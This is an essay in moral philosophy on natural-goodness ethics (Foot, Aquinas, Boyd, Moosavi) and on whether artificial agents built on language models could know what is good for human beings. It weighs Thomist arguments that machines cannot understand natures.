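Moosavi proposes another way to connect Foot's view with biology. She starts from accounts that explain function by how living things maintain themselves. On such an account, the heart has the function of pumping because pumping keeps the animal alive, and the living animal in turn keeps its heart alive. Functions would then serve the organism, as Foot wanted, and not just its genes. But Moosavi doesn't think we can learn everything about human flourishing from biology.

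Even if life-forms are real, we still have to decide between honesty and opportunism. Moosavi says that people characteristically live by recognising reasons and acting on them, so a trait is good in human beings only if it is compatible with reasoning well. She admits that this doesn't by itself show which traits pass the test, and that we have to find that out by moral argument. This is close to what Finnis and Grisez said about Aquinas. Moosavi's view protects Foot's theory from the objection about elephant seals, but it also means that we can't use a description of human life to settle a moral dispute unless the description already includes some moral conclusions.

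### Two direct defences of essences

Indian rhinoceroses have one horn and African rhinoceroses have two. In "Resurrecting Biological Essentialism" (2008), the philosopher Michael Devitt argues that something in the animals themselves must explain this difference. Their ancestry explains how they came to have their horns, but an embryo grows one horn or two because of what is inside it. Devitt concludes that the essence of a species consists at least partly of inner, mostly genetic properties. Such an essence doesn't require every rhinoceros to look the same.

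If Devitt is right, Hull was wrong to give up essences. But Devitt's essences can't set the standard that Thomists need. Our genes help explain both why we can walk upright and why so many of us get back pain, but nothing in them shows that walking is the achievement and back pain the defect.

David Oderberg, a Thomist, defends essences of the older kind in *Real Essentialism* (2007). He defines a human being as a rational animal, and he takes this definition to identify a form, not a set of genes. On his view, a baby who can't speak has a human form, and with it the power to reason, though she can't use it yet. This answers Hull's point about babies, because Hull looked for traits that all human beings display, while Oderberg is talking about powers they may have but be unable to use.

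Oderberg's essences could set a standard, since a power is a power to do something and can fail to do it. But his definition doesn't distinguish the proper use of reason from its misuse, so we can't use it to show that bearing grudges is a defect.

### Kinds held together by causes

The American philosopher Richard Boyd argued that there can be real kinds without essences of either sort. In "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), he described kinds as clusters of properties that certain causes tend to keep together. Wolves, for example, tend to have thick fur and keen noses and to hunt in packs. They share these features because they interbreed, develop in similar ways and face similar dangers. No single feature is necessary, so a wolf with no sense of smell is still a wolf. Some animals may also be neither clearly wolves nor clearly dogs, as we would expect if species evolve gradually.

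Boyd thought that moral goodness was a cluster too. Human beings need food, medical care, love, friendship, a chance to work with others, control over their own lives, and things to learn and enjoy. He claimed that in favourable conditions these goods support one another. For example, people who trust their neighbours can share work more easily, and sharing work gives them time for their friends. Education, democracy and good manners can help keep the cluster together. For Boyd, an action or a character trait is good to the extent that it promotes these goods and whatever holds them together.

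Boyd was a Cornell realist, like Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink. According to Moosavi, the Cornell realists think that non-moral natural properties make up moral properties, but that we can pick out the resulting type only in moral terms. They therefore don't need to define "good" in non-moral language, so Moore's open questions aren't a problem for their view. Boyd thought that a word refers to a kind if the kind has regulated people's use of the word in a way that tends to make their beliefs about the kind more accurate. So people could talk about goodness while being wrong about much of it.

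But *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations* (Millum, 2008) describes a different natural kind, based on the biological function of morality, that could explain equally well whatever naturalists use moral goodness to explain. Boyd would then need a reason to say that our word "good" refers to his cluster and not to something that natural selection favoured.

### What each would study to learn whether friendship is good

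Suppose a follower of Boyd wants to know whether friendship is good. She might study a few thousand people for twenty years to see whether those with close friends recover faster from illness, learn more, and treat strangers better. She would also ask whether health and learning make it easier to keep friends. If the benefits ran in both directions, friendship would belong to the cluster. She might find that some friendships don't belong, such as those in a gang whose members prosper by robbing other people.

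A Thomist who begins with human nature can use the same research, but she would treat its results as evidence of which human powers friendship completes. People can talk, understand one another's thoughts, and want something for another person's sake, but they can do little of this alone. A Thomist who begins with practical reason would ask what people seek when they spend an evening with friends, and whether it makes sense to want it for its own sake.

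A Thomist and a follower of Boyd would usually agree about what is good for people. They might disagree, though, about an imaginary pill that removes the need for friends. People who take it live alone, stay healthy and cheerful, work well with colleagues, and never miss anyone. Boyd's follower would have good reason to conclude that friendship matters much less for them, because it no longer meets a need or supports their other goods. The Thomist would say that the pill has harmed them, much as a drug that made blind people indifferent to their blindness would not restore their sight.

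Many people would side with the Thomist, but she has to explain how she knows that the pill is like this drug and not like one that takes away a craving for cigarettes. She can't rely only on the pill's effects on health or mood, because none of them are bad. She needs to know that friendship is part of a complete human life and smoking isn't.

### Moral Twin Earth

The American philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons object to Boyd's theory of how "good" gets its meaning by adapting a thought experiment of Hilary Putnam's. Putnam imagined a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers had a different chemical composition. People there call it "water", but many philosophers agree with Putnam that their word means something different from ours. If someone there said "Water isn't H2O", she wouldn't be contradicting our chemists.

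In papers published in the early 1990s, Horgan and Timmons imagined a Moral Twin Earth, whose people use "good" and "right" as we do, to settle what to do and to judge one another. In their example, the consequences of actions regulate our use of these words, but strict duties regulate theirs. If someone on Earth says it is right to break a promise to save two lives, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says it isn't, Boyd's theory seems to imply that they are talking about different properties and so don't disagree. Yet they certainly seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the meaning of "right" doesn't depend on which property regulates its use.

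In "The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth" (2016), Janice Dowell replied that speaking our own language tells us what our words mean but gives us no special insight into the language of an imaginary planet. This weakens the objection, but people on Earth have also used moral words under very different influences. A duellist who thought it right to kill a man over an insult seems to disagree with us, and we don't need to imagine his language. Boyd could answer that the duellist's use of "right" and ours both respond, however badly, to the same human needs.

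Thomists can explain the shared meaning more easily, by saying that people on both planets use "good" for what completes a thing, so the visitor understands our word. If she shares our nature, at least one of us is wrong about promises. But Horgan and Timmons suggest that her people may differ from us psychologically, perhaps by feeling more guilt and less sympathy. If this amounts to a difference in nature, a Thomist may have to say that each side is right about its own kind. The disagreement would then disappear again, although we would still be arguing about whether to save the two people.

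### How much of a nature we need to know

Aquinas was modest about how well we know the essences of things. In his sermons on the Apostles' Creed, he said that no philosopher had ever fully understood the nature of a single fly, and that one had spent thirty years in solitude trying to understand bees. In *On Being and Essence*, he wrote that we often don't know what makes one kind of material thing essentially different from another, so we describe the difference by its outward effects.

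Aquinas thought something similar about our knowledge of ourselves. In the *Summa*, he says that a person knows she has a soul because she notices that she is thinking, but can find out what a soul is only by careful inquiry, which many people have got wrong. If moral knowledge required a full account of human nature, hardly anyone would have any, but Aquinas plainly believed that ordinary people know it is wrong to steal.

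Modern writers have raised the same problem for Foot. Schwartz argues that we can't construct a reasonably comprehensive account of human nature and proposes a way to make moral judgements with incomplete knowledge. Land (2019), in *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot*, doubts that we can know the kinds and functions that Foot's theory relies on.

The history of beekeeping suggests that people can know what a living thing needs even if their knowledge of its nature is incomplete. Aristotle thought that a king ruled the hive, and many beekeepers believed this until the seventeenth century, when dissection showed that the "king" laid the eggs. They knew very little about what bees are, but they had learned from keeping them that a hive needs flowers nearby and shelter in winter, and that it soon fails without its "king".

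We can know that loneliness is bad for children without being able to say what a human being essentially is. Oderberg and Boyd could agree on this.

Familiarity with human beings helps less when people disagree about which tendencies belong to human life. Aristotle had that familiarity, yet he argued in the *Politics* that some people were slaves by nature because they could follow reason but couldn't deliberate for themselves. Knowing these people better would have corrected him, whereas a definition wouldn't have helped, since he already thought that human beings were rational. He needed to notice how well slaves could reason, and perhaps to ask what slavery had done to those who seemed unable to.

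To know that the people who took the pill have lost something, we also need to know whether friendship completes a human being who neither wants nor needs friends. Being familiar with people who do need friends, however many, does not seem to settle this. A Thomist must either find a deeper account of human nature or trust her judgement that friendship is worth having for its own sake.

### In what sense the Thomist view is a naturalism

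Foot called her theory naturalistic, but philosophers disagree about whether it is. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy thought that someone could accept it and still be a non-naturalist, because it says only that morality depends on human nature. Lott agrees with him. Moosavi thinks that Foot and her ally Rosalind Hursthouse were claiming more than this, and reconstructs their reasoning roughly as follows:

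1. Non-human life-forms are natural.
2. What is good in a plant or an animal depends on its life-form.
3. So facts about what is good in plants and animals are natural facts.
4. Facts about what is naturally good in human beings are of the same kind.
5. So they are natural facts too.
6. Moral goodness is a case of what is naturally good in human beings.
7. So facts about moral goodness are natural facts.

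Moosavi thinks these facts can be natural even if scientists couldn't discover all of them and we couldn't state them in non-evaluative language. We may be unable to recognise an oak without already having the concept of a life-form, but nobody concludes from this that oaks are non-natural.

This seems right about oaks, so the fourth step is the important one. Moosavi supports it by treating practical reason as a power of our species, comparable to sight. What counts as seeing well depends on how an animal lives, and she thinks what counts as reasoning well depends on how human beings live. She admits this account needs more work, and that our judgements about reasoning have a hold on us that judgements about eyesight don't.

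Thomism is naturalist in much the same way as Foot's theory. Aquinas thinks an oak's goodness is in the oak and a person's is in the person, and that people can learn a great deal about both without revelation. He doesn't posit a separate realm of moral facts, as some non-naturalists do.

But Aquinas understood nature differently from most naturalists. He believed that living things have ends because God directs them, and he argued that the human intellect doesn't work through any bodily organ, so the human soul can survive death. Hursthouse explicitly leaves immortal souls out of her account of human nature, and Moosavi notes that if having such a soul is what makes us human, we can't assume that human nature is natural in the way an oak's is. An atheist who accepts only Lisska's theory of natural dispositions can use Moosavi's argument unchanged. Aquinas could use it for oaks and wolves,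 but he would deny that human reason is the same kind of power as sight.

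## Whether falling short of one's nature gives a reason to act

Suppose that natures exist and set standards, and that the human standard includes honesty. An embezzler then has a defective will, much as a lame bobcat has a defective leg. He might accept all this and still ask why he should give the money back.

His question makes sense, because we don't always think that a thing ought to meet the standard for its kind. Hlobil and Nieswandt point out in *Foot without Achilles' Heel* that someone can coherently say that a batch of land mines is defective and that it should be. We can also know what a flourishing mosquito is like without thinking that mosquitoes ought to flourish. Judging how good a thing is of its kind therefore seems different from judging what anyone ought to do. Diem notes that philosophers regularly treat the gap between facts and values as the same as Hume's gap between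 "is" and "ought", but facts about a thing's nature might bridge the first gap without bridging the second.

### McDowell's rational wolf

In "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), the philosopher John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires reason. Ordinary wolves join the hunt without wondering whether to, but this one can consider alternatives. It notices that it could take its share of the meat without helping the others bring down the deer, and it asks why it should hunt with the pack.

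We could tell the wolf that wolves need to hunt together. But this is a natural-historical judgement, which allows exceptions. Human beings have 32 teeth, but it doesn't follow that I do. Similarly, it doesn't follow from what wolves need that this wolf needs to hunt today.

McDowell thought there was a more fundamental problem. Even if we convince the wolf that it is a defective wolf, it can ask why that should matter to it. In a passage that Hlobil and Nieswandt quote, he wrote that once a creature can reason, the nature of its species "abdicates from a previously unquestionable authority" over its behavior.

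The same question interrupts an argument about human beings:

1. Human beings keep their promises.
2. I am a human being.
3. So I would be defective as a human being if I broke this promise.
4. So I have a reason to keep it.

The third step follows by Thompson's rule for judging defects. The fourth needs a further premise, perhaps that everyone has a reason to avoid being defective in this way. The wolf would want us to defend that premise.

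McDowell thought that people can have reasons to be honest, and that a good upbringing gives them a "second nature" that lets them recognise reasons they would otherwise miss. An honest woman who finds a wallet with the owner's name inside takes the name as a reason to return the wallet. If she wonders whether the name really is a reason, she has to rely on her understanding of honesty and of other things she values. She may also think about what human beings need, but she has to judge for herself how much that matters.

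### Reason as part of human nature

Foot's defenders can reply that the wolf is a poor comparison. It had a complete way of life before it could reason, so it can regard that life as separate from its reason. Human beings have never had a complete way of life without reason. We find food, choose partners and bring up children partly by thinking and talking about how to do it. A person who resists an impulse and asks whether to act on it is doing something characteristic of human beings, so she is still acting within her nature.

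They can add that anyone who asks for a reason is already using practical reason. The embezzler wants a good answer, so he accepts that people can reason well or badly about what to do. Foot thought that what counts as reasoning well, like what counts as seeing well, depends on how a species lives. If reasoning well as a human being includes treating other people's trust as a reason, then the embezzler reasons badly, and he can hardly say he doesn't care about reasoning well when he has just asked for a reason.

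According to the London Review of Books' *Good Things*, Foot held in the 1970s that the badness of murder gives a person no more reason to avoid it than English table manners give her to keep her fork out of her right hand. She has a reason only if she wants to follow the rule. By the time of *Natural Goodness*, Foot thought that acting on moral reasons was part of being rational. On this view, as Voorhoeve (2009) explains in *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Foot, asking why we should do what is rational means asking for a reason "where reasons must a priori have come to an end".

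In *Rationality and Goodness* (2004), Foot tested theories of rationality against a real case. A farm boy from the Sudetenland refused to join the SS, knowing that the Nazis would hang him for it. If rationality were only looking after oneself, his choice would have been irrational. Foot thought it was rational, and that any theory that implied otherwise was mistaken.

The boy refused to join the SS because of what its members had to do to other people, not because joining would make him a defective human being. Hlobil and Nieswandt answer McDowell with this sort of distinction, between a person's reason for acting and the explanation of why it is a reason. On their reading, Foot appeals to human nature only in the explanation, so she never needed to claim that we should care about being good human beings.

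They compare this with logic. One example is the argument "If it is raining, the match is off. It is raining. So the match is off." Anyone can see that this reasoning is good without knowing why, and a philosopher who discovers why has not found a missing premise. If every inference needed a further premise, nobody could finish an argument.

This is a good reply to the wolf's question as McDowell asked it, and it removes the need for the fourth step in the argument about promises. But the embezzler can still ask whether his employer's trust really is a reason for him, which is a different question, and the reply gives us no new way to answer it. Hlobil and Nieswandt say that we can't pick out flourishing human beings to study unless we already know something about good practical reasoning, and that we get this knowledge from our upbringing. So they defend the claim that human nature makes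 certain things reasons, but they give up much of the claim that we learn what those reasons are by studying human nature. Grisez and Finnis reached a similar position by a different argument.

### Hildebrand's challenge to Thomists

Hildebrand distinguished three ways in which something can be important to a person. An undeserved compliment matters to me only because I enjoy it. A glass of water matters when I'm thirsty because it does me good. But he thought some things are important in themselves. A neighbour calls for my love, and a great painting for my admiration, whether or not I enjoy or benefit from them.

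*Why Ought We Be Good?* argues that Aquinas's theory lacks categorical norms, and it uses this third kind of importance to explain them. Such norms have to move us independently of any natural desire, even the desire for our own perfection. "Since I'm hungry, I ought to eat" isn't categorical, even though everybody gets hungry, because it depends on a desire.

The paper first criticises Thomists who begin with human nature. It takes an example from McInerny: Joe weighs 250 pounds, and being overweight is unhealthy, so he ought to go on a diet. But Joe can ask why he ought to be healthy. Similarly, a woman who wants to get to London ought to take the London train, but that doesn't settle whether she ought to go there.

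The paper also argues that these Thomists face an infinite regress. Suppose that "Joe ought to diet" means only that dieting would be healthy for him. This account of "ought" is supposed to be correct, but "correct" is also a normative word, so it needs its own descriptive account, which must itself be correct, and so on without end. This argument is less convincing than the question about London. A Thomist can say that an account is correct if it is true, and its truth doesn't depend on the next account in the series.

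Thomists who begin with practical reason have a better answer to Joe, because they hold that everyone ought to pursue what is good. But Aquinas thought the will can't help seeking goodness in general. The paper objects that nobody can be obligated to do what she can't avoid doing, and that all our other obligations would then depend on a desire we never chose. If someone kidnaps me and makes me play baseball at gunpoint, I have no obligation to follow the rules, even if there is no other game to play. The paper adds that Thomists can't even say that anyone ought to accept Thomism.

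One good answer from Aquinas's defenders is that the will has to seek goodness in general, but it doesn't have to seek any particular good. The embezzler can't help wanting something that seems good to him, but he can choose whether to take the money, and his obligation concerns that choice.

A desire for the good may also be a condition of having obligations without being the reason for them. The paper allows that a person might have to be conscious, or even have desires, to be under an obligation. The man who inherited his neighbour's field could not act on any reason if nothing seemed good to him, but his reason for returning the field is that it belongs to his neighbour. Aquinas says that people want the virtuous good for its own sake, so he can accept much of what Hildebrand says about things important in themselves.

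The comparison with baseball is also weaker than it seems. The kidnapped player would rather go home, so he can judge the game by other aims. Someone who wanted to stop pursuing the good would have to see something good in stopping. The paper disagrees and cites Augustine, who wrote that when he stole some fruit he loved the wrongdoing and not the fruit. Aquinas replied that Augustine must have wanted something else, such as impressing his friends or doing something forbidden. Augustine gives Aquinas some support by admitting that he would not have stolen the fruit alone.

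A sound argument for Thomism would be a good reason to accept it. The paper compares reasons that depend on our desires to a gold watch offered as a bribe for accepting a theory. But unlike the watch, a sound argument bears on whether the theory is true, even if we never chose to want the truth.

So Thomists can explain why obligations bind people who would like to ignore them. But on their best explanation, the man has reason to return the field because his neighbour owns it, not because returning it would complete his own nature. This is close to what Scotus and Hildebrand thought.

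### Mutants and aliens

If the fact that a neighbour owns something or is suffering gives us a reason to act, it may also give one to creatures of another kind. Woodcock raises this question using cases of mutants and aliens.

Some distant ancestor of ours was probably more sympathetic than anyone else of her time. Like the first meerkats to give alarm calls, she counts as defective unless we revise our description of her kind. But Foot's defenders can't count every useful mutation as an improvement, because they think what benefits an animal must help it live well as the kind of animal it is. Woodcock's example is the first vervet monkey to make a special alarm call for eagles, which was a new way of staying alive and not just a better version of what vervets already did.

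Most of us would say that the sympathetic ancestor was better than her companions, and we wouldn't change our minds if we learned that she had left fewer descendants. We can't have learned that she was better by looking at the way of life her kind had at the time.

Aliens raise the problem more directly. As Woodcock notes, norms that are based on the human life-form don't apply to Martians or elves, yet it seems odd to have nothing to say about honesty among creatures so much like us. He mentions only in passing that some aliens might be vicious.

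We can imagine a rational species whose members keep their promises to one another, look after their sick and write poetry. When they come of age, each normally torments a captive from another species for a month. Those who refuse become weak and withdrawn, and never form friendships. If we judge these aliens as Foot judged wolves, we have to call those who refuse defective and count cruelty as a good trait in the rest.

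In "What Is It to Wrong Someone?" (2004), Thompson says that Foot's view allows for intelligent creatures for whom prudence is the only basic virtue, or whom justice would only weaken. Foot claimed that human beings are not like that. She could also say that no such species exists, but her theory doesn't rule it out.

Even if cruelty is good in these aliens, we can ask separately whether they wrong their captives. A man who drinks himself to death may act badly without wronging anyone, because wronging someone means failing to give her what one owes her. Thompson argues that two people can owe each other things only if it is no accident that they and others like them understand what is owed. He imagines two peoples on either side of the Alps who happen to have developed identical laws of contract. Two traders, one from each side, meet and go through a ceremony that both regard as binding.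 Thompson thinks they have not made a contract, because each is relying on his own people's law.

Thompson suggests that if justice comes from the human life-form, as Foot and Aquinas thought, it can at best join human beings to one another. Aliens would then not wrong us by tormenting us. A gentler species might have a nature that made it bad for its members to hurt any rational creature, but even they would not wrong *us* by hurting us. Thompson regards this as part of a puzzle, since Kantians have a problem too. If reason arose separately on two planets, as eyes have arisen several times on earth, it would seem to be an accident that both species understood justice.

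His example is more convincing for contracts, which depend on a practice that both sides share, than for torture. The captive's pain doesn't depend on a shared practice, and an alien who understands how much it hurts seems to know enough to be capable of wronging her.

### Accepting that good differs from one rational kind to another

Someone who agrees with Foot could accept that cruelty is good in these aliens. Woodcock points out that different rational species could still have similar virtues, since those that survive by cooperating in similar ways would probably need them. We could also defend ourselves against the cruel aliens, as shepherds defend their sheep against wolves even though the wolves are doing nothing unjust.

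This answer fully preserves the claim that we know what is good only through specific natures. We would study how the aliens live to find out whether cruelty was good in them. But accepting it means giving up the belief that a captive's pain counts against tormenting her, whoever the tormentor is, and many people are more certain of that belief than of any theory about natures.

Woodcock thinks the same answer causes problems on earth. In Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon* (1981), a murderer named Francis Dolarhyde believes he has become something greater than a man. Woodcock argues that if we decide for ourselves how to describe a life-form, it is hard to tell Dolarhyde that he is wrong about his. On Thompson's view, a creature belongs to a life-form through descent, so Dolarhyde is human whatever he believes, because his parents were human. But he could still ask why he should follow the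 norms of his species, which Woodcock distinguishes from asking why he should count himself a member of it.

### A good that all rational creatures share

Aquinas held that vice is contrary to human nature because it is contrary to reason. If cruelty is contrary to reason, it is a vice in any rational creature, and the aliens' way of life is a disorder of their whole species. Their victims would also have a complaint that any rational creature could understand.

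Woodcock warns that if Foot's followers say the norms of practical reason are the same for every rational species, their view becomes Kant's with a "lofty but dispensable taxonomic backstory". This criticism applies less to Aquinas, because he thinks reason grasps goods such as knowledge and life in society, as well as testing principles for consistency. A Thomist can also say that being a rational animal is itself a nature. If we take Oderberg's definition strictly, aliens with bodies, senses and reason are human beings.

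But then we would know that cruelty is wrong by knowing what reason requires of anyone, not by knowing how human beings in particular live. We would need to know about specific natures only to apply this knowledge, for example to find out what hurts an alien. Thomists would also have to show that reason does rule out cruelty. The aliens are consistent, plan well and value friendship, so it is no easier to find a mistake in their reasoning than in the embezzler's.

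### God as the good of every creature

Aquinas also believed that God is the highest good and that rational creatures find complete happiness only in union with God. If so, the aliens would have the same final end as us, however differently they lived. His definition of natural law covers any rational creature that shares in God's eternal law. Church Life Journal's *Human Flourishing, Morality, and God* explains that for Aquinas the moral order, like everything else, depends on God as its ultimate cause.

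If God is the source of every creature's understanding of justice, it need not be an accident that we and the aliens both have it. In a footnote, Thompson considers whether God might populate several planets according to a single idea, so that their inhabitants shared one life-form. Inhabitants of different planets could then wrong one another even if they had never met.

This answer depends on God's existence, and it doesn't yet account for the cruel aliens. A Thomist would probably say that God could not create a rational species that needed cruelty to be complete. If she has to learn this by studying natures, discovering such aliens would be evidence against her. If she says instead that creating them would be unworthy of a good God, she already knows that cruelty is bad, and she didn't learn this from the nature of the creatures that practise it. She couldn't have learned it by studying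 what kind of thing God is either, since Aquinas held that God does not belong to a kind.

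## Whether an artificial agent could know what is good for human beings

Suppose an old man has stopped seeing his friends, and his daughter describes him to an artificial agent, a computer system that takes in information and acts on it, and asks whether she should worry. The agent replies that old people who lose touch with their friends often suffer for it, and lists signs that would help her tell whether he is content or ill. This is good advice, but we can still ask whether the agent knows that friendship is good for her father.

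Many artificial agents run on language models. Engineers train these models on an enormous amount of human writing to predict how text continues, then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A language model has never had a friend, though it was trained on more writing about friendship than anyone could read in a lifetime.

### What each view requires of a knower

The abilities expected of a moral agent depend on the moral theory, as Groff and Symons point out in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* Kantians expect agents to act on pure practical reason, for example, while followers of Hume expect them to feel certain sentiments. What is expected of a knower likewise depends on the theory of moral knowledge.

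On the non-naturalist view, an artificial agent would need the least acquaintance with human life. If we know basic moral truths by reflection, as we know truths about prime numbers, then an artificial agent that understood the concepts and could reason well might know them too. It would need to learn about human beings only to apply those truths, for instance to find out that isolation hurts old men.

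A language model learns its moral views from what people have written rather than by reflecting from scratch. If natural selection has distorted our moral beliefs, as Street argues, the model has probably picked up the same distortions, so its agreement with us is not independent evidence that our beliefs are true. An agent that had never read human writing and still concluded that cruelty is wrong would be much better evidence for non-naturalism.

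A Platonist like Murdoch would also require the ability to attend to people justly. The woman in her example had to overcome her snobbery and jealousy before she could see her daughter-in-law this way. An artificial agent may have no jealousy to overcome, but it might still be unable to pay this sort of attention.

Boyd's theory is the easiest for an artificial agent to satisfy. If goodness is a cluster of human goods that support one another, the agent could learn about it by studying thousands of people for twenty years, or by analysing existing studies. Its word "good" would also plausibly refer to that cluster, because on Boyd's account the cluster has regulated how people use the word, and the agent has learned the word from people.

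Thomists who begin with human nature also think that we learn what is good for human beings by finding out what human beings are. If Lisska is right that human nature consists of dispositions that tend towards certain ends, a non-human observer might discover those dispositions. But it would face the same difficulty as a human Thomist in showing that the pill that removes the need for friends is harmful.

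Finnis thinks the girl who asks about the moon learns that knowledge is good partly by wanting answers and enjoying them. Thompson similarly thinks we know something of the human form from within. If an artificial agent wants nothing and lives no human life, it has to rely on what people report. That may still be enough for knowledge. An obstetrician who has never given birth knows a great deal about labour, some of it only because women have told him.

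The difference between the girl and the agent becomes clear when reports conflict. Suppose the girl's brother says that knowledge is worthless except for passing exams, and the same claim appears in half the books in the library. The girl can recall what it was like to understand why the moon changes shape. The agent can compare the reports, ask who has tried what, and notice that people who have come to understand something rarely want to return to ignorance. This is good evidence of what people find good, but on Finnis's view the agent would still lack the insight that the reports express.

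### The argument that no machine knows natures

Many Thomists would reject all these possibilities, because they think that no machine understands anything. Their main reason comes from Aquinas's account of what it is to understand. He thought that we understand a thing by taking in its form without its matter, and he argued in the *Summa* that if the intellect were made of matter, it could know only individual things. We can apply his reasoning to computers like this:

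1. To understand what a triangle is, one must grasp what belongs to every triangle.
2. Whatever exists in matter is particular. A triangle drawn in ink, for instance, has sides of particular lengths.
3. So no state of a material thing can be a grasp of what belongs to every triangle.
4. A computer is wholly material.
5. So a computer can't understand what a triangle is.

If this is right, a computer can't understand what a human being is either, and so it can't know what completes one. In the Thomistic Institute lecture *What Can We Learn from Aquinas About AI?*, Klima (2025) reasons from Aquinas that human intelligence rests on immaterial universal concepts and so differs in kind from even a fully general artificial intelligence. He still thinks such a system could help people understand things.

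The American Thomist Edward Feser reaches the same conclusion by asking what intelligence is. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues had argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence, which they explained as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human being can do. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) replies that this is like defining gold as a yellow metal, which would include pyrite. He thinks their account would likewise include a good imitation of intelligence. For Feser, the essence of intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason from one proposition to another. He adds that skill in mathematics or language follows from intelligence but isn't its essence.

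Feser thinks we already know from how computers work that they can't do this. A computer responds to the physical properties of the symbols it processes, not to their meanings. Since the letters "love" usually go with the concept of love, a program that responds only to the letters can produce sentences much like ours. He compares this to stage magic. However good a conjuror's tricks are, we know they aren't magic, because sleight of hand isn't the kind of method that could produce it.

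Tabaczek (2024) writes in *Virtuous AI?* that to know natures in the Thomist sense, a machine would have to grasp the forms of things and their ends, as well as the first principles of action, which depend on understanding what goodness and truth are. He doubts that AI systems can do this. He also thinks that a computer has no end of its own, since it is an artefact that engineers have assembled from parts and it gets its goals from a program.

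Tabaczek credits machines with more than Feser does. He suggests that a system which picks out general features of a kind of thing from many examples has "machine-based" understanding. A medical system that holds information about a patient and the conditions in which that patient would flourish might even have machine-based prudence. On this view, the daughter could reasonably rely on the agent's advice about her father, although the agent doesn't know in the full sense what a human being is.

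In *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Pakaluk approaches the question by considering what happens when people discover that they have contradicted themselves. He describes a Protestant who believes that Scripture is the only rule of faith. Someone points out that Scripture doesn't state this rule or list its own books. The man may ignore the problem or spend years thinking it through, but either response changes him.

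In the classical tradition, to understand something is to become one with it by taking in its essence, so accepting a contradiction damages the mind that accepts it. Pakaluk says no such damage occurs in an AI, which can affirm a contradiction whenever a user's prompt calls for one. He says an AI predicts the speech of those who understand things, without understanding anything itself.

Pakaluk is right that a person can be ashamed of a contradiction and that we have no good reason to think a language model is. But people also contradict themselves to please whoever they are talking to, and we don't conclude that they have never understood anything. Engineers can also train a model to check its answers and correct the inconsistent ones. He would call this debugging and not repentance. The distinction matters for character, but less clearly for knowing whether friendship is good for old men.

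*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from two Vatican departments, makes a similar case by criticising the assumption that "intelligence" is univocal, meaning the same in human beings and in AI. In its account, human intelligence belongs to the whole person and can grasp the nature and meaning of things by abstraction, whereas in AI the word refers only to performing tasks. The note concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but can't think, and that between a machine and a human being, only the human being is truly a moral agent.

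The Vatican also gives a reason that doesn't depend on abstraction: people learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and a device that works only with data can't match these experiences. This is closer to Thompson and Finnis than to the argument about triangles. It is also easier to accept, since someone who thinks that human beings are wholly material could agree that an agent which has never been ill is missing something. But it implies only that the agent would know less about human life than we do, not that it would know nothing. The note says that AI can't "currently" replicate moral discernment, which is surprisingly cautious if machines are incapable of thought.

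### Does understanding have to be immaterial?

The argument about triangles depends on its third step. A triangle drawn in ink has sides of particular lengths, but the printed word "triangle" is also made of ink, and it stands for every triangle. So a particular thing can represent something general. Thomists answer that the word does this only because people have given it a meaning, and that this meaning must have a source. This is a fair answer about ink, but it leaves open whether a brain or a computer could represent something general in another way.

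John Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher, thought that a material mind might think in universal terms by representing many things without distinguishing between them. Such a representation would be like a blurred photograph that fits any of a hundred dogs. A Thomist can reply that the photograph fits them all only because it leaves out details, and that it would fit a stuffed dog equally well, so it doesn't represent what it is to be a dog.

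This reply works for photographs but less well for a system that can tell dogs from wolves and stuffed dogs, explain the difference, and work out what an animal will need if it is a dog. If a Thomist says that the system still only simulates understanding, she needs to say what it lacks other than immateriality, or her opponent will think she has assumed the conclusion.

Feser's contrast between symbols and meanings would also show that brains don't understand anything, since nerve cells respond to chemicals and electrical charges, not to meanings. Thomists accept this conclusion because they think human beings understand through an intellect that isn't a bodily organ. The argument about machines therefore depends on the argument that human understanding is immaterial, and it won't persuade anyone who thinks we understand with our brains.

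The comparison with stage magic has a similar weakness. We know that a conjuror's tricks aren't magic because we know how they work, and because nobody thinks magic has a mechanism. We know much less about what produces understanding. If human understanding has a mechanism, then finding a mechanism in a computer doesn't show that the computer lacks understanding.

Commenters on Feser's blog raised further difficulties. One asked how children learn what words mean when they have only sounds, gestures and other physical events to learn from. Another asked whether the argument implies that there is anything a computer will never be able to do. If it doesn't, a machine could in principle give better moral advice than any human being without knowing that any of it was true.

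A third reader accepted that ordinary computers don't think but suggested that God could give a soul to a sufficiently sophisticated robot. He noted that human parents also arrange matter in a way that produces a new rational being. Someone replied that a machine is an artefact, whose form its makers impose from outside, while a human being is a natural substance. But if God gave the robot a rational soul, it would presumably stop being a mere artefact. So even for a Thomist, the argument leaves open whether something people build could ever come to understand, and shows only that building it wouldn't be enough.

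### Angels know natures they don't share

If an artificial agent could understand things, would it also have to be human to know what is good for human beings? A vet knows what is good for dogs without being a dog, but she is an animal too, who knows what it is like to be hungry or in pain. Aquinas's angels are a better test because they have no bodies and have never eaten, fallen ill or brought up a child.

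According to the *Summa*, angels know material things, including individual people. They have no senses, so they know these things through forms that God gave them when he created them, rather than by observation. Aquinas also thought that angels guard human beings and guide them towards the good, which they could hardly do without knowing what that good is.

He did think their knowledge had limits. Angels can't see a person's private thoughts directly and have to infer them from signs, as a doctor can tell something about a patient's emotions from his pulse, though angels are much better at it. So an angel watching over the old man would know that human beings need friends but would have to work out from his behaviour whether he was lonely.

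Aquinas therefore can't say that a knower must share human nature to know the human good. But he can keep his account of knowledge by inclination. An angel has no bodily desires, so it would know chastity as a man who has studied ethics does, not by inclination as a chaste man does.

The example of angels does not show that a computer could know human nature. *Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology* argues that we can't bridge the gap between computers and Aquinas's angels, because angels understand intuitively, without reasoning from one thing to another. Angels also get their knowledge from God, who made human nature, whereas a language model gets its information from people, who are often wrong about themselves. But even if computers are unlike angels, Aquinas believed that many angels know what is good for us, and one such knower would be enough to show that this knowledge doesn't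 require being human.

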